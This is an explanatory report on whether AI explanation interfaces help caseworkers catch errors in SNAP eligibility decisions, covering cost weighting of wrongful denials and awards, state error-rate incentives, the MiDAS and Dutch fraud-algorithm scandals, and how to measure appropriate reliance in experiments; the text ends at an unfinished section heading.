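# Do AI explanations help experts catch errors in eligibility decisions?

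## Eligibility decisions, the tools that advise on them, and the errors to be caught

An eligibility decision settles whether a person qualifies for a benefit, a service or a legal outcome, and for how much. Magesh, Martin and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) that government agencies in the United States decide more cases a year than the whole federal court system. Caseworkers are trained to decide these cases or advise on them, and they work in public agencies or in nonprofit organisations that help people apply.

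More and more caseworkers have software that advises them on eligibility decisions. Florida lawmakers, for example, included an AI system that checks eligibility for food aid in the state's 2027 budget, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*. Both the software and the caseworker can make errors. An explanation interface is the part of the tool that shows why it gave its advice or what the advice is based on. It is meant to help caseworkers notice the model's errors and their own.

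### One application, from form to decision

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), once known as food stamps, helps about 42 million Americans buy food each month. States decide who gets benefits, under federal rules. Ruth Kessler is an invented applicant, but the rules and amounts that follow are those in force from October 2026.

Ruth has just turned 60. She lives with her daughter Dana, who earns $2,200 a month before tax, and looks after Dana's eight-year-old son. Ruth has a pension of $900 and spends $178 a month on medicines. Rent and utilities come to $1,450, and the family has $1,500 in savings. Ruth's brother uses his own money to pay $250 a month directly to the bank towards an old debt of hers.

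After Ruth sends in the form, a caseworker must interview someone from the household, according to *Regulatory Basis for Interviews* from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees the program. The state normally has 30 days to reach a decision, or seven in urgent cases. At the interview, the caseworker asks about gaps in the form, resolves inconsistencies and tells the household what proof to bring. Ruth brings identification, Dana's pay slips, the lease, her pharmacy receipts and a bank statement. The statement shows $250 a month coming from an account that belongs to nobody in the household, so the caseworker has to ask about it.

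The Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2026) describes the rules in full. The three of them count as one household because they buy food and cook together. Most households must pass two income tests, one on gross income and one on net income, which is what remains after certain deductions. A household with a member aged 60 or over faces only the net test. USDA's *SNAP* (2026), a memorandum with the year's amounts, lists the limits for three people as $2,960 gross and $2,277 net. Most states have used an option to loosen the federal tests, but this example assumes that Ruth's has not and that her household meets the work and citizenship rules. To calculate net income, the caseworker deducts a standard $217, a fifth of earnings, Ruth's medical costs above $35, and then any housing costs above half of the remaining income. The benefit is the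 maximum for the household's size, $808, minus 30% of net income.

The remaining question is whether the $250 counts as income. Under the federal regulation, eCFR's *§ 273.9 Income and deductions*, money that a relative pays from his own pocket to a household's creditor is not income, but wages that an employer diverts to a third party for a household expense are. The two can look much alike on a bank statement, and this case depends entirely on which one the $250 is.

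| Monthly amounts | Brother pays; caseworker leaves it out | Brother pays; caseworker counts it as income | Dana earns $2,450; employer diverts $250 of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross income | $3,100 | $3,350 | $3,350 |
| Standard deduction | −$217 | −$217 | −$217 |
| Earnings deduction | −$440 | −$440 | −$490 |
| Medical deduction | −$143 | −$143 | −$143 |
| Housing deduction | −$300 | −$175 | −$200 |
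| Net income (limit $2,277) | $2,000 | $2,375 | $2,300 |
| Result | $208 a month | Refusal | Refusal |

Given the actual facts of Ruth's case, the household should get $208 a month. A caseworker who counts the brother's payment as income would refuse a family that qualifies. If the money were really part of Dana's wages, refusal would be correct, and a caseworker who treated it as a gift would pay a family that does not qualify.

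Ruth then receives a notice. In Maryland, for instance, applicants who are refused are told why, and those who disagree can take the matter up with the office and then ask for a fair hearing, according to the Maryland Department of Human Services' *Eligibility Rules*. An appeal catches a mistake only if the applicant suspects one and has the energy to pursue it, and an applicant has little reason to contest an award that is too generous.

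SNAP quality reviews check for both overpayments and underpayments, but only in a sample of cases. State reviewers re-examine about 50,000 cases a year, and federal reviewers re-examine roughly half of those, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*. The program pays more than 22 million households a month. USDA (2026) announced a national payment error rate of 10.62% for fiscal year 2025, a figure that adds overpayments and underpayments together.

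A separate statistic, the case and procedural error rate, covers refusals and is easy to misread. According to USDA, a refusal counts as faulty if the outcome was wrong, the state sent the notice late, or the notice left out required wording. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger advocacy group, gives the national rate for fiscal 2024 as 43.81% and treats it as a sign that states are turning eligible people away. Magesh and colleagues write that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect, which appears to be the same kind of figure. The share of refused households that qualified must be lower, since some of the faults are purely procedural, but how much lower can't be worked out from the rate alone.

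Other programs follow a similar process, but the difficulties differ. In unemployment insurance, they lie less in arithmetic and more in finding out what happened. As Magesh and colleagues describe it, the adjudicator (the usual title there) has to establish whether the claimant earned enough and whether she lost the job through no fault of her own. The former employer also gives an account. If it conflicts with the claimant's, the adjudicator sends out further questions, sometimes for weeks, and either side may appeal.

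### Where a tool can enter

A tool can be used at several points in handling Ruth's application. One kind produces a risk score, an estimate of how likely a case is to involve fraud or a mistake. A model learns from old cases which features tended to go with fraud or mistakes, and a caseworker who sees a score of, say, 81 out of 100 looks harder at the file.

Another is a suggested answer to a policy question. The caseworker asks a chatbot, "a relative pays my client's debt directly, is that income?" and it drafts a reply. The company Nava built such a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles, which prompted the experiment that Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues report in *LLMs in social services* (2026).

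Software can also work through the whole case and produce a rule-by-rule recommendation: three people, one aged 60, gross test not applicable, net income $2,000, pay $208. It can do this without machine learning. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, count fixed-rule systems as AI, including those that set applicants' benefits by a points total. They acknowledge that others would reserve the term for more sophisticated technology, but argue that simpler systems can do similar harm.

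Finally, the tool can wait until the caseworker has decided and then check the decision. Magesh and colleagues note that the US Social Security Administration uses AI to flag possible errors in disability decisions. A check made before the benefit is paid is called a pre-payment review.

Some tools fall outside this scheme. Magesh and colleagues built one with Colorado's labour department that drafts follow-up questions for the claimant and the employer. It influences which facts go into the case file but doesn't advise on the outcome.

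What an interface can usefully show depends on the type of tool. A risk score rests only on statistical associations. A policy answer should rest on a passage that the caseworker can open and read. A rule-by-rule recommendation follows a series of steps, and she can redo any of them by hand. A check on a finished decision can point to the entry that looks wrong.

### What "false positive" means

Because these tools predict different things, the term "false positive" can refer to opposite errors. If a model predicts who is eligible, a false positive means paying someone who does not qualify. If a model looks for fraud or mistakes, a false positive means flagging someone who does qualify. A vendor who promises few false positives may be promising to protect the budget or to protect claimants, so a buyer should ask which.

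This report uses three plainer terms to avoid the problem. A **wrongful award** is granting or paying something to a person who does not qualify for it. A **wrongful denial** is refusing, cutting or ending something for a person who does. Either can involve all or part of a benefit, so underpaying someone by $64 is a wrongful denial of $64. A **false alarm** is a tool's warning about a case that is correct. It takes up a caseworker's time, but it becomes a wrongful denial only if somebody acts on it, as Michigan did when it relied on a faulty model to accuse thousands of unemployment claimants of fraud.

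### Errors of the model and errors of the expert

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban trace the failures of automated systems to three causes, any of which could affect Ruth: mistakes in turning rules into code, bad or limited input data, and the loss of human judgement about unusual circumstances.

Suppose the state's records give Ruth's year of birth as 1967 instead of 1966. The software would calculate her age as 59, apply the gross test, compare $3,100 with $2,960 and recommend refusal, applying the rules correctly to wrong data. A risk model could also be wrong about her. If money from outside the household often went together with undeclared earnings in past cases, a model that has learned this pattern will give Ruth a high score, although her brother can account for every dollar. The pattern may hold on average but not in her case. A programmer may also have misread the regulation and coded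 every third-party payment as income, or a chatbot may cite a paragraph of the state manual that does not exist. Each error requires a different check. The caseworker has to compare the record with Ruth's identification, the risk score with her file, or the software's answer with the regulation, or look up the chatbot's citation.

Caseworkers make mistakes of their own. A caseworker may miss the pharmacy receipts at the end of a long upload, and without the medical deduction, Ruth's benefit drops from $208 to about $144. Or the caseworker may read everything but misapply a deduction. One test question from Gosciak and colleagues concerns the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which a 70-year-old may deduct but a 40-year-old without a disability may not. The medical deduction begins in the month a person turns 60, according to guidance from the State of Connecticut, so Ruth's receipts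 would not have counted a month earlier.

Inconsistency is harder to see because it shows up only when two colleagues handle the same kind of case and reach different results. Magesh and colleagues use the phrase "benefits roulette" for a system in which the outcome may depend more on who handles the claim than on its facts. Other errors come from missing information. If a claimant gets a raise and forgets to report it, the model and the caseworker will both be wrong, so their agreement doesn't prove that the decision is correct.

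### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following the tool's advice when it is wrong. A caseworker knows that a gift paid to a creditor is not income, but she sees a recommendation to refuse Ruth, assumes she has missed something, and refuses. Under-reliance means rejecting the tool's advice when it is right. The caseworker believes that the $250 counts as income, the tool correctly leaves it out, and she overrides it. Ruth loses her food aid in both cases. Anything that makes caseworkers more willing to accept advice will tend to reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance, unless it also helps them tell good advice from bad.

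The same interface can help experts correct their own errors and lead them to adopt the model's. Gosciak and colleagues gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles a test of 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP. Some worked alone, while the others saw a chatbot suggestion beside each question. The researchers had fixed in advance which suggestions were right, and correct and incorrect suggestions were displayed in the same way. On hard questions, caseworkers were correct 22% of the time when working alone and 68% of the time with a correct suggestion. On easy questions, an incorrect suggestion reduced accuracy from 75% to about 30%.

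That last figure is based on only four easy questions, so its exact size is unreliable, though incorrect suggestions also lowered accuracy on medium and hard questions. The caseworkers were also answering test questions and advising clients, not deciding real cases. In the same experiment, they under-relied on the chatbot when it was right. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right, though they would have scored 100% by following all the suggestions.

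### Why explanations were expected to help

The argument for explanations is that they give the caseworker something to check. Given only "Refuse: net income $2,375", she must either trust the recommendation or redo the work. Given "Refuse: net income $2,375, including $250 a month from the applicant's brother", she can spot the mistake if she knows the rule. When the reasons are sound, the explanation can also correct her own misreading. Gosciak and colleagues make this argument for quoting policy word for word, which would let caseworkers find and verify the answer themselves. They add that doing so takes time and motivation, and 37% of their participants failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions closely. The argument also assumes that the reasons shown are the ones the advice is based on, that the caseworker knows enough to judge them, and that the error is visible in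 the explanation. If the model never read Ruth's pharmacy receipts, an accurate list of everything it did use will still look correct.

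## Working out what each kind of wrong decision costs

Suppose Ruth's caseworker has read the whole file and still can't tell whether the $250 on the bank statement is a gift from Ruth's brother or part of Dana's wages. She thinks wages are somewhat more likely. Whether she should refuse the household on that basis depends on how bad a wrong refusal would be compared with a wrong approval. The threshold at which a tool should recommend refusal depends on the same comparison.

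### The threshold for refusing

Let p be the probability that the applicant is ineligible, D the cost of a wrongful denial and A the cost of a wrongful award. A refusal is a mistake only if the applicant qualifies, which has probability 1 − p, so refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D. An award is a mistake only if the applicant does not qualify, so awarding has an expected cost of p × A. Refusing costs less when

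(1 − p) × D < p × A

which rearranges to

**p > D / (D + A)**

If a wrongful denial is five times as bad as a wrongful award, then D = 5 and A = 1, and the threshold for refusing is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the caseworker puts the chance of wages at 60%, refusing has an expected cost of 0.4 × 5 = 2 and awarding has an expected cost of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so she should award. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 0.5 and she should refuse. For an agency that gives no weight to wrongful denials, D and the threshold are both zero, so any doubt is enough to refuse. If it gave no weight to wrongful awards instead, it would never refuse anyone.

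Only the ratio of D to A matters, so a buyer can work it out from a tool's settings. If a tool recommends refusal above a threshold t, the implied D/A is t/(1 − t). A threshold of 0.5 gives the two mistakes equal weight, and a threshold of 0.2 gives a wrongful award four times the weight of a wrongful denial, whether or not anyone at the agency chose that weighting.

The formula needs the probability of ineligibility. A risk score of 81 out of 100 can be read as an 81% chance that an applicant is ineligible only if someone has checked past scores against outcomes. A score for "fraud or mistakes" will also flag households that qualify but receive the wrong amount.

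The caseworker can also phone Dana's employer. Suppose the call costs a tenth as much as a wrongful award and always settles the question. With D = 5 and A = 1, awarding without a call has an expected cost of p, refusing without one costs 5 × (1 − p), and the call costs 0.1. The call has the lowest expected cost whenever p is between 0.10 and 0.98. A warning that only prompts a check can therefore have a much lower threshold than a recommendation to refuse.

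### Who bears the costs

Counting only benefit money, the two mistakes cost the same. States typically approve SNAP households for six or 12 months at a time, according to *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026), a report from the left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. Over six months, a wrongful denial would cost Ruth's family $1,248 in food aid, and a wrongful award of the same benefit would cost the public the same amount. D would equal A if neither mistake had other consequences. Any other ratio has to be justified by those consequences, which fall on different people.

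| Type of cost | After a wrongful denial | After a wrongful award |
|---|---|---|
| Food and rent | The household eats less or uses rent money for food | The household has extra money until someone finds the mistake |
| Public money | The government keeps money that it owes | Taxpayers fund the benefit until the state recovers it |
| Debt | The household may borrow to cover the gap | The household usually has to repay |
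| Appeals and corrections | The applicant prepares for a hearing and staff redo the case | Staff trace and collect the overpayment, and the household may contest it |
| Trust | People who qualify may stop applying | Taxpayers may lose confidence in the program |

As states recover wrongly awarded benefits, the cost of the error shifts from the public to the household. Bergh and Rosenbaum write that households typically have to repay overpaid benefits even when the mistake was not theirs, and that state agencies were at fault for more than half of the dollars overpaid in fiscal 2023. States usually collect by cutting the monthly benefit until they have the money back, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud*. A family that wrongly received $208 a month for six months would owe $1,248 that it had already spent on food.

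### Arguments over the weights

The argument for a high D starts from the applicants' circumstances. Magesh and colleagues write that incorrect denials impose severe costs on vulnerable people. A family with $1,500 in savings can't easily wait for a hearing, and money that arrives months later doesn't replace missed meals. Incorrect denials are also less likely to be discovered, since that usually takes an appeal. Bergh and Rosenbaum add that a technically accurate program isn't successful if it fails to reach the people who need it.

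The argument for program integrity starts with the $10.1 billion in payment errors that USDA reported for fiscal 2025. Bergh and Rosenbaum break down the national error rate of 10.62% into overpayments of 9.28% and underpayments of 1.33%, so states overpaid about seven dollars for every dollar they underpaid. ALEC, a conservative advocacy group, argues that overpayments waste taxpayers' money and cause public distrust, though it also says that underpayments harm the families who rely on the program. Distrust also matters to applicants, because the program's budget depends on political support.

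States have decided who gets SNAP, while the federal government has paid for all the benefits. A state that overpaid could face a federal penalty, but it was mostly spending federal money, so it bore only a small part of A. In *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, a Cato Institute article, Turman (2026) objects to letting states with high error rates keep billing federal taxpayers for improper benefits. This is a good reason to make states bear more of the cost of a wrongful award, but not to make them bear less of the cost of a wrongful denial.

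*What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026), from APHSA, the association of state and local human services agencies, explains that the payment error rate is not a fraud rate. According to Bergh and Rosenbaum, most overpayments went to households that qualified for SNAP but received the wrong amount. The 9.28% overpayment figure therefore mostly measures wrong amounts, and a tool that refused more applicants would be a poor way to reduce it.

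None of this yields a precise ratio, and the 5 to 1 used above is only an illustration. Choosing the ratio is a political decision that a legislature or an agency's leadership should make openly before anyone configures a tool. The agency can then compare two interfaces by using the same ratio to weight the mistakes that remain with each.

### What states pay for SNAP errors

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–21* (2025) gives states a strong financial reason to reduce payment errors. From October 2027, they will pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits, and their share will depend on their payment error rate.

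| State's payment error rate | State's share of benefits | Yearly bill if it issues $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | $0 |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | $50 million |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | $100 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | $150 million |

The share applies to all the benefits a state issues, including the correct ones. If a state issues $1 billion, raising its error rate from 9.99% to 10% adds $100,000 in errors and $50 million to its bill. Colorado's rate for fiscal 2025 was just above 10%, at 10.09%, and Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate its bill at about $210 million. A rate a tenth of a point lower would reduce that to about $140 million.

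For the first year, a state may choose between its payment error rates for fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026. After that, the rate from three years earlier applies. According to Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026), 35 states would have to pay based on their 2025 rates. Six would pay 5%, 16 would pay 10% and 13 would pay 15%.

The law also delays the charge for states with rates of about 13.33% or more. Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate that New Jersey, which reduced its rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in a year, may now owe roughly $100 million. Alaska, with a rate of 23.15%, owes nothing in the first year. CBS News reports that the National Governors Association and APHSA want Congress to give every state two more years. Turman argues against a delay.

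Some states may respond by leaving SNAP entirely. Four state agencies said in an APHSA survey that they could consider it, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP. If a state left, everyone there who qualified would lose the benefit, however accurate the caseworkers had been.

### Where wrongful denials fit in

A state's payment error rate is the sum of its overpayments and underpayments, divided by the total benefits it paid. Reviewers disregard errors of up to $58 a month (the fiscal 2026 limit) if the household qualifies for benefits.

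A household that the state wrongly refused received nothing, so it appears in neither total. APHSA lists application denials among the things the rate does not measure. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* says that payment error rates cover households that received benefits. In FRAC's extreme example, a state that refuses every application makes no payment errors.

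Refusing people who qualify can leave a state with a higher payment error rate. Corinth (2026), in *Paying for Payment Errors*, a working paper from the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, shows that enrolling a household lowers the state's rate if the household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the state's current rate. Correct payments add to the total paid without adding to the errors. A state therefore has reason to enroll people whose eligibility it can easily establish. The risk is to people like Ruth, who qualify but whose circumstances are hard to verify.

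Corinth's result fits into the threshold formula. If the only doubt about Ruth's household is whether it qualifies at all, its expected error as a share of its benefit is p. A state at the national rate of 10.62% that cared only about that rate would do better to refuse the household once p passed about 0.11, compared with the threshold of 0.83 when D = 5 and A = 1.

If the state correctly pays Ruth's household $208, it can make about $22 more in errors elsewhere without raising its error rate. The implied cost of a wrongful denial is therefore $22. If the state wrongly pays the $208, it adds $208 in errors, but the larger total paid offsets $22 of that, so the implied cost is $186. For this state, a wrongful award is more than eight times as costly as a wrongful denial. For a state with a 6% error rate, it is almost 16 times as costly, so a state with a lower error rate needs less doubt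 to justify a refusal. From October 2027, a state that pays a share of benefits will also save that share whenever it refuses someone.

The incentive reverses when a household clearly qualifies and only the amount is in doubt. Corinth calculates that in a state with a 10% error rate, underpaying a household by $100 raises the rate as much as overpaying it by $122. A state that wants a low error rate therefore has an incentive to choose the higher amount when the amount is uncertain, but to refuse households whose eligibility is doubtful.

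Federal reviewers do examine refusals, but Bergh and Rosenbaum say that no penalty for wrongful denials matches the one for payment errors. According to FRAC, a state whose case and procedural error rate is above the national average has to submit a corrective action plan, and the 2018 farm bill ended the bonuses that once rewarded low rates. WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) reports that Florida has bought software to reduce its payment error rate. An agency that does this could build the imbalance into the tool unless it sets its own weights for the two kinds of error.

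It is unclear whether states have already begun refusing more people who qualify. The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026. Corinth compared states by how much they stood to gain from a lower error rate. Caseloads fell by 10.3% in the states with the most to gain, 7.0% in states with error rates already below 6%, and 7.2% in states with rates high enough to qualify for a delay. Excluding Arizona, where the caseload halved, the drop in the first group was 9.0%. The differences were not statistically significant, and Corinth notes that his method can't detect an effect common to all states.

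*SNAP Participation Losses Far Exceed CBO's Estimates*, a Center on Budget and Policy Priorities analysis reprinted by Truthout, found by contrast that average monthly participation in fiscal 2026 was on course to be about 4.5 million people lower than the year before. The Congressional Budget Office had predicted a fall of 2.8 million. The analysis calls the coming charge on states the most likely reason for the gap. That is plausible, but the forecasters may also have underestimated the effect of the law's new work requirements. Neither comparison shows how many of the people who left SNAP still qualified for it.

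### Where the 44% figure comes from

Magesh and colleagues claim that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect. They cite a federal web page on the case and procedural error rate, which USDA gave as 44% for fiscal 2022. That rate includes procedural faults such as late notices, and it covers decisions to end or suspend benefits as well as denials.

In the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's breakdown for fiscal 2023, the overall error rate was 44.5%, but reviewers found the decision itself inaccurate in 17% of cases. They classed another 2% as "insufficient" and 81% as accurate. The federal data therefore support the claim that about one in six decisions to refuse, end or suspend benefits was inaccurate, but not the claim that 44% of denials are incorrect, if "incorrect" means that the household should have received the benefit.

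Procedural faults can still do harm. In the same year, the state sent no notice in 7% of cases, and someone who never hears of a decision is unlikely to appeal it.

The 17% figure probably excludes some wrongful denials. FRAC explains that if an applicant can't get through to a caseworker for the interview, the state records a failure to complete the interview and counts the denial as proper. Software that checks the caseworker's reasoning would find no mistake in that file.

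Even the lower figure is serious if wrongful denials are weighted heavily. Suppose that 17 of 100 such decisions are inaccurate, that all 17 wrongly denied households that qualified, and that the other 83 households did not qualify. If one wrongful denial counts as much as five wrongful awards, the denials have a total weight of 17 × 5 = 85. Paying all 100 households would have produced 83 wrongful awards, for a slightly lower total of 83. If both errors count equally, the decisions total 17, compared with 83 for paying everyone.

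### False accusations in Michigan and the Netherlands

A false accusation of fraud costs a person more than an ordinary refusal, because the agency also demands money back and may add a fine. In 2013, Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraudulent unemployment claims. It led to false accusations against more than 20,000 claimants, according to Magesh and colleagues, and some faced fines of up to $100,000.

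More than 1,000 people declared bankruptcy because they couldn't pay the debts MiDAS assigned them, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*. In 2024, roughly a decade after the accusations, the state finalized a $20 million settlement over 3,000 wrongly accused people, or about $6,700 each before any legal fees. Michigan Public describes the notices as automated messages and doesn't mention a caseworker reviewing them before they went out.

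An agency that treats a false accusation of fraud as no more harmful than a wrong refusal will set its threshold for accusations too low. If a false accusation does 50 times as much harm as letting one fraudulent claim through, the formula gives a threshold of 50/51, or about 0.98. A score high enough to justify a second look at a claim may be far too low to justify a demand for repayment.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the national tax administration used an algorithm that led to unjustified fraud accusations against tens of thousands of families. Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, write that the accusations drove many households into poverty or deeper into it. They discuss the scandal alongside three other Dutch systems for detecting benefit fraud. They argue that the people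 responsible for operating these models could in theory have filtered out the flawed predictions, but did not.

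## Measuring whether people catch more errors

An agency that has weighted the two kinds of error still needs to know how many of each its caseworkers make with a given interface. Accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, is not enough to show this, because it can be the same for two interfaces even though caseworkers follow far more wrong advice with one of them.

### The same accuracy from two interfaces

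Imagine 1,000 claims that a caseworker must either award or refuse. She decides each one alone, and a tool then makes its own recommendation.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker right | 700 | 100 |
| Caseworker wrong | 150 | 50 |

The caseworker is right on 800 claims when she works alone, and the tool is right on 850. She now sees the tool's recommendations and may change her answers. We assume she keeps her answers on the 750 claims where she and the tool already agree, so the interface can affect her accuracy only on the other 250.

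Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced two rates for cases like these. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often people accept a correction, and relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often they hold on to a right answer when the advice is wrong:

**RAIR = cases where the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the advice right**

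**RSR = cases where the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was right and the advice wrong**

Both run from 0 to 1, and someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on each. In the example, the number of right final answers is

700 + 150 × RAIR + 100 × RSR

Suppose interface A produces a RAIR of 0.6 and an RSR of 0.6, while interface B produces a RAIR of 0.8 and an RSR of 0.3. The caseworker is right on 700 + 90 + 60 = 850 claims with A and 700 + 120 + 30 = 850 with B. With B she follows 70 wrong recommendations instead of 40, but she corrects 30 more of her own mistakes. She would also be right on 850 claims if she approved every recommendation without reading it.

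Suppose a wrongful denial counts as 5 points of harm and a wrongful award as 1. The total then depends on whether the tool or the caseworker makes each kind of error. Assume first that, on the 250 disputed claims, the tool's mistakes are all denials of people who qualify and the caseworker's are all awards to people who don't. The total is then 40 × 5 + 60 × 1 = 260 for interface A and 70 × 5 + 30 × 1 = 380 for interface B. The last column of the table reverses this assumption. The table leaves out the 50 claims that both the tool and the caseworker get wrong, because they add the same amount to every row.

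| | Right answers | Cost if the tool wrongly denies and the caseworker wrongly awards | Cost if the tool wrongly awards and the caseworker wrongly denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker alone | 800 | 150 | 750 |
| Tool alone | 850 | 500 | 100 |
| Interface A | 850 | 260 | 340 |
| Interface B | 850 | 380 | 220 |

Under the first assumption, A is better than B, but the caseworker does the least harm with no tool, even though she is least accurate that way. Under the second, B is better than A, and the tool alone is best. An agency can't learn which assumption applies to it from a test that records only whether each answer was right.

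Real experiments show the same problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing a model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. Their RAIR was 64.3%. Their RSR was 64.6%, so when they were initially right and the model was wrong, they gave up the right answer about a third of the time.

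Scores that combine following right advice with overriding wrong advice can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

RAIR and RSR leave out every case in which the person and the tool agreed at the start. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because nobody can tell whose judgement the person was relying on. The two rates therefore miss some errors. The figures from Chanda and colleagues imply that six of the 23 correct answers that people abandoned were ones the model had also got right. A full account therefore includes both rates and the number of wrongful denials and wrongful awards that remain.

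### Doing better than either alone

Complementary performance means that person and tool together do better than either does alone. If P stands for performance, Schemmer and colleagues write the condition as

**P(person with tool) > max(P(person alone), P(tool alone))**

In the example, the caseworker has to be right on more than 850 claims. Compared with the tool alone, she gains 100 × RSR claims by rejecting wrong advice and loses 150 × (1 − RAIR) by rejecting right advice. She improves on the tool only if

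100 × RSR > 150 × (1 − RAIR)

The caseworker gains 60 right answers and loses 60 with interface A, and gains 30 and loses 30 with interface B, so neither interface passes. An interface with a RAIR of 0.7 and an RSR of 0.6 would pass, with 865 right answers. An agency can apply the same condition to costs by requiring a lower total cost than either the caseworker or the tool achieves alone.

If people do better with an AI's help than alone, that is a much weaker result when the AI is more accurate than they are. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a group of studies in which people given explanations did better than people alone but never better than the AI alone. The AI was considerably more accurate than the people in all of these studies, so the explanations may simply have persuaded people to follow it. The paper also lists 29 tests of explanations on particular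 tasks. In 21 of them, people and AI together did not outperform the better of the two. In three more they did, but recommendations with confidence scores and no explanations had the same effect. In the other five, the explanations could account for some of the improvement, and in each case they helped people check the answer itself, for example by highlighting a path through a maze.

In the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, Los Angeles caseworkers scored 49% without a chatbot and 76% with chatbots that were 96% to 100% accurate. The gain was large, but caseworkers using the chatbots still scored at least 20 points below the chatbots themselves.

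An agency may still want the tool. If the law requires a person to make the decision, the agency can't use the tool alone, so the comparison with unaided caseworkers matters most. The tool's own score then shows how much good advice caseworkers are not using.

### Four arms

A sound test of an explanation interface compares four conditions, or arms, on the same kind of cases.

| Arm | What it is for |
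|---|---|
| Person alone | Shows which errors staff make without help |
| Tool alone | Shows how good the advice is |
| Person with bare advice | Compared with the person alone, shows the effect of the recommendation |
| Person with advice and explanation | Compared with bare advice, shows the effect of the explanation |

The tool-alone arm takes no staff time, since the agency only has to run the software on the test cases. The bare-advice arm is easy to leave out, but without it nobody can tell whether the explanation had any effect. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trial in which anaesthetists predicted low blood oxygen during surgery. The anaesthetists did better with both a risk prediction and an explanation than with neither, but the prediction alone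 could have accounted for the entire improvement.

Amarasinghe and colleagues had three professional fraud analysts at an online retailer review real past transactions. The analysts saw the transaction data alone, then the data with a model's fraud score, and then the data and score with one of three kinds of explanation, each listing the six most influential facts. The score raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2% and cut the average decision time from 79 seconds to 51. None of the explanations improved decisions further, and two of them added about 15 seconds per case. That would add about four hours over 1,000 claims, so a test should record time as well as errors.

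The researchers also added two placebo arms, one in which the "explanation" was a random choice of facts and one in which it was irrelevant details, such as the last two digits of an internet address. The analysts' decisions were about as good with these as with the real explanations. If a real explanation helps, a placebo arm can show whether the improvement comes from its content or from people working differently when something extra is on the screen.

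With only three analysts, the researchers had to run the main stages in a fixed order, so practice could explain some of the gain in speed. An agency with more staff can vary the order and give each caseworker different cases in each arm.

### Real cases, real staff and real conditions

An earlier study with the same retailer and three analysts reported that explanations significantly increased accuracy. In that study, half of the transactions were fraudulent, compared with 15% of those that analysts normally review. The analysts could only accept or reject a transaction, although in their daily work they can also pass it to a senior colleague. The study also treated all errors as equally costly. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all three features, used more transactions, and found no benefit from the explanations. Because they made the changes together, the result doesn't show which mattered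 most.

Their cost measure also shows why an agency should decide before the test how heavily to weight each type of error. It was the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions, with a missed fraud weighted more heavily than a blocked sale of the same value. The fraud score improved accuracy by almost six points but made no appreciable difference to this measure. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, while the analysts caught about as much fraud as before.

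In eligibility decisions, caseworkers can ask for another document or phone an employer, which is the equivalent of passing a case upwards. A test that allows only "award" or "refuse" would force caseworkers to guess whether Ruth's $250 was a gift, when in practice they could find out. The researchers should record how often caseworkers ask for more information and how much time it takes, because an interface that prompts a phone call in every case would prevent errors but slow every decision.

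The participants should be the people who will use the tool. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. Twenty used lay participants, usually recruited online, and seven used simulated AI. A lay participant who doesn't know the rule about payments to creditors can't recognise a violation of it, even if the interface clearly displays the $250.

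Caseworkers in the test should also have the time, manuals and interruptions they have at work. Gosciak and colleagues asked their participants not to look anything up, which kept outside sources from affecting the comparison but removed a way of catching errors. They did include participants who failed the attention check in their main results, reasoning that caseworkers also have competing demands on their attention.

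RAIR and RSR can be calculated only if people answer before they see the advice, and 20 of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed included this two-step procedure. Many real tools show the recommendation as soon as the file opens. Answering first may make a caseworker more careful, so a two-step test could make such a tool look safer than it is. A test can instead show the advice immediately and compare advised caseworkers with an unaided group, as Gosciak and colleagues did. This comparison measures the average effect of wrong advice, but not what any one advised caseworker would have answered alone.

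### Enough wrong advice to measure

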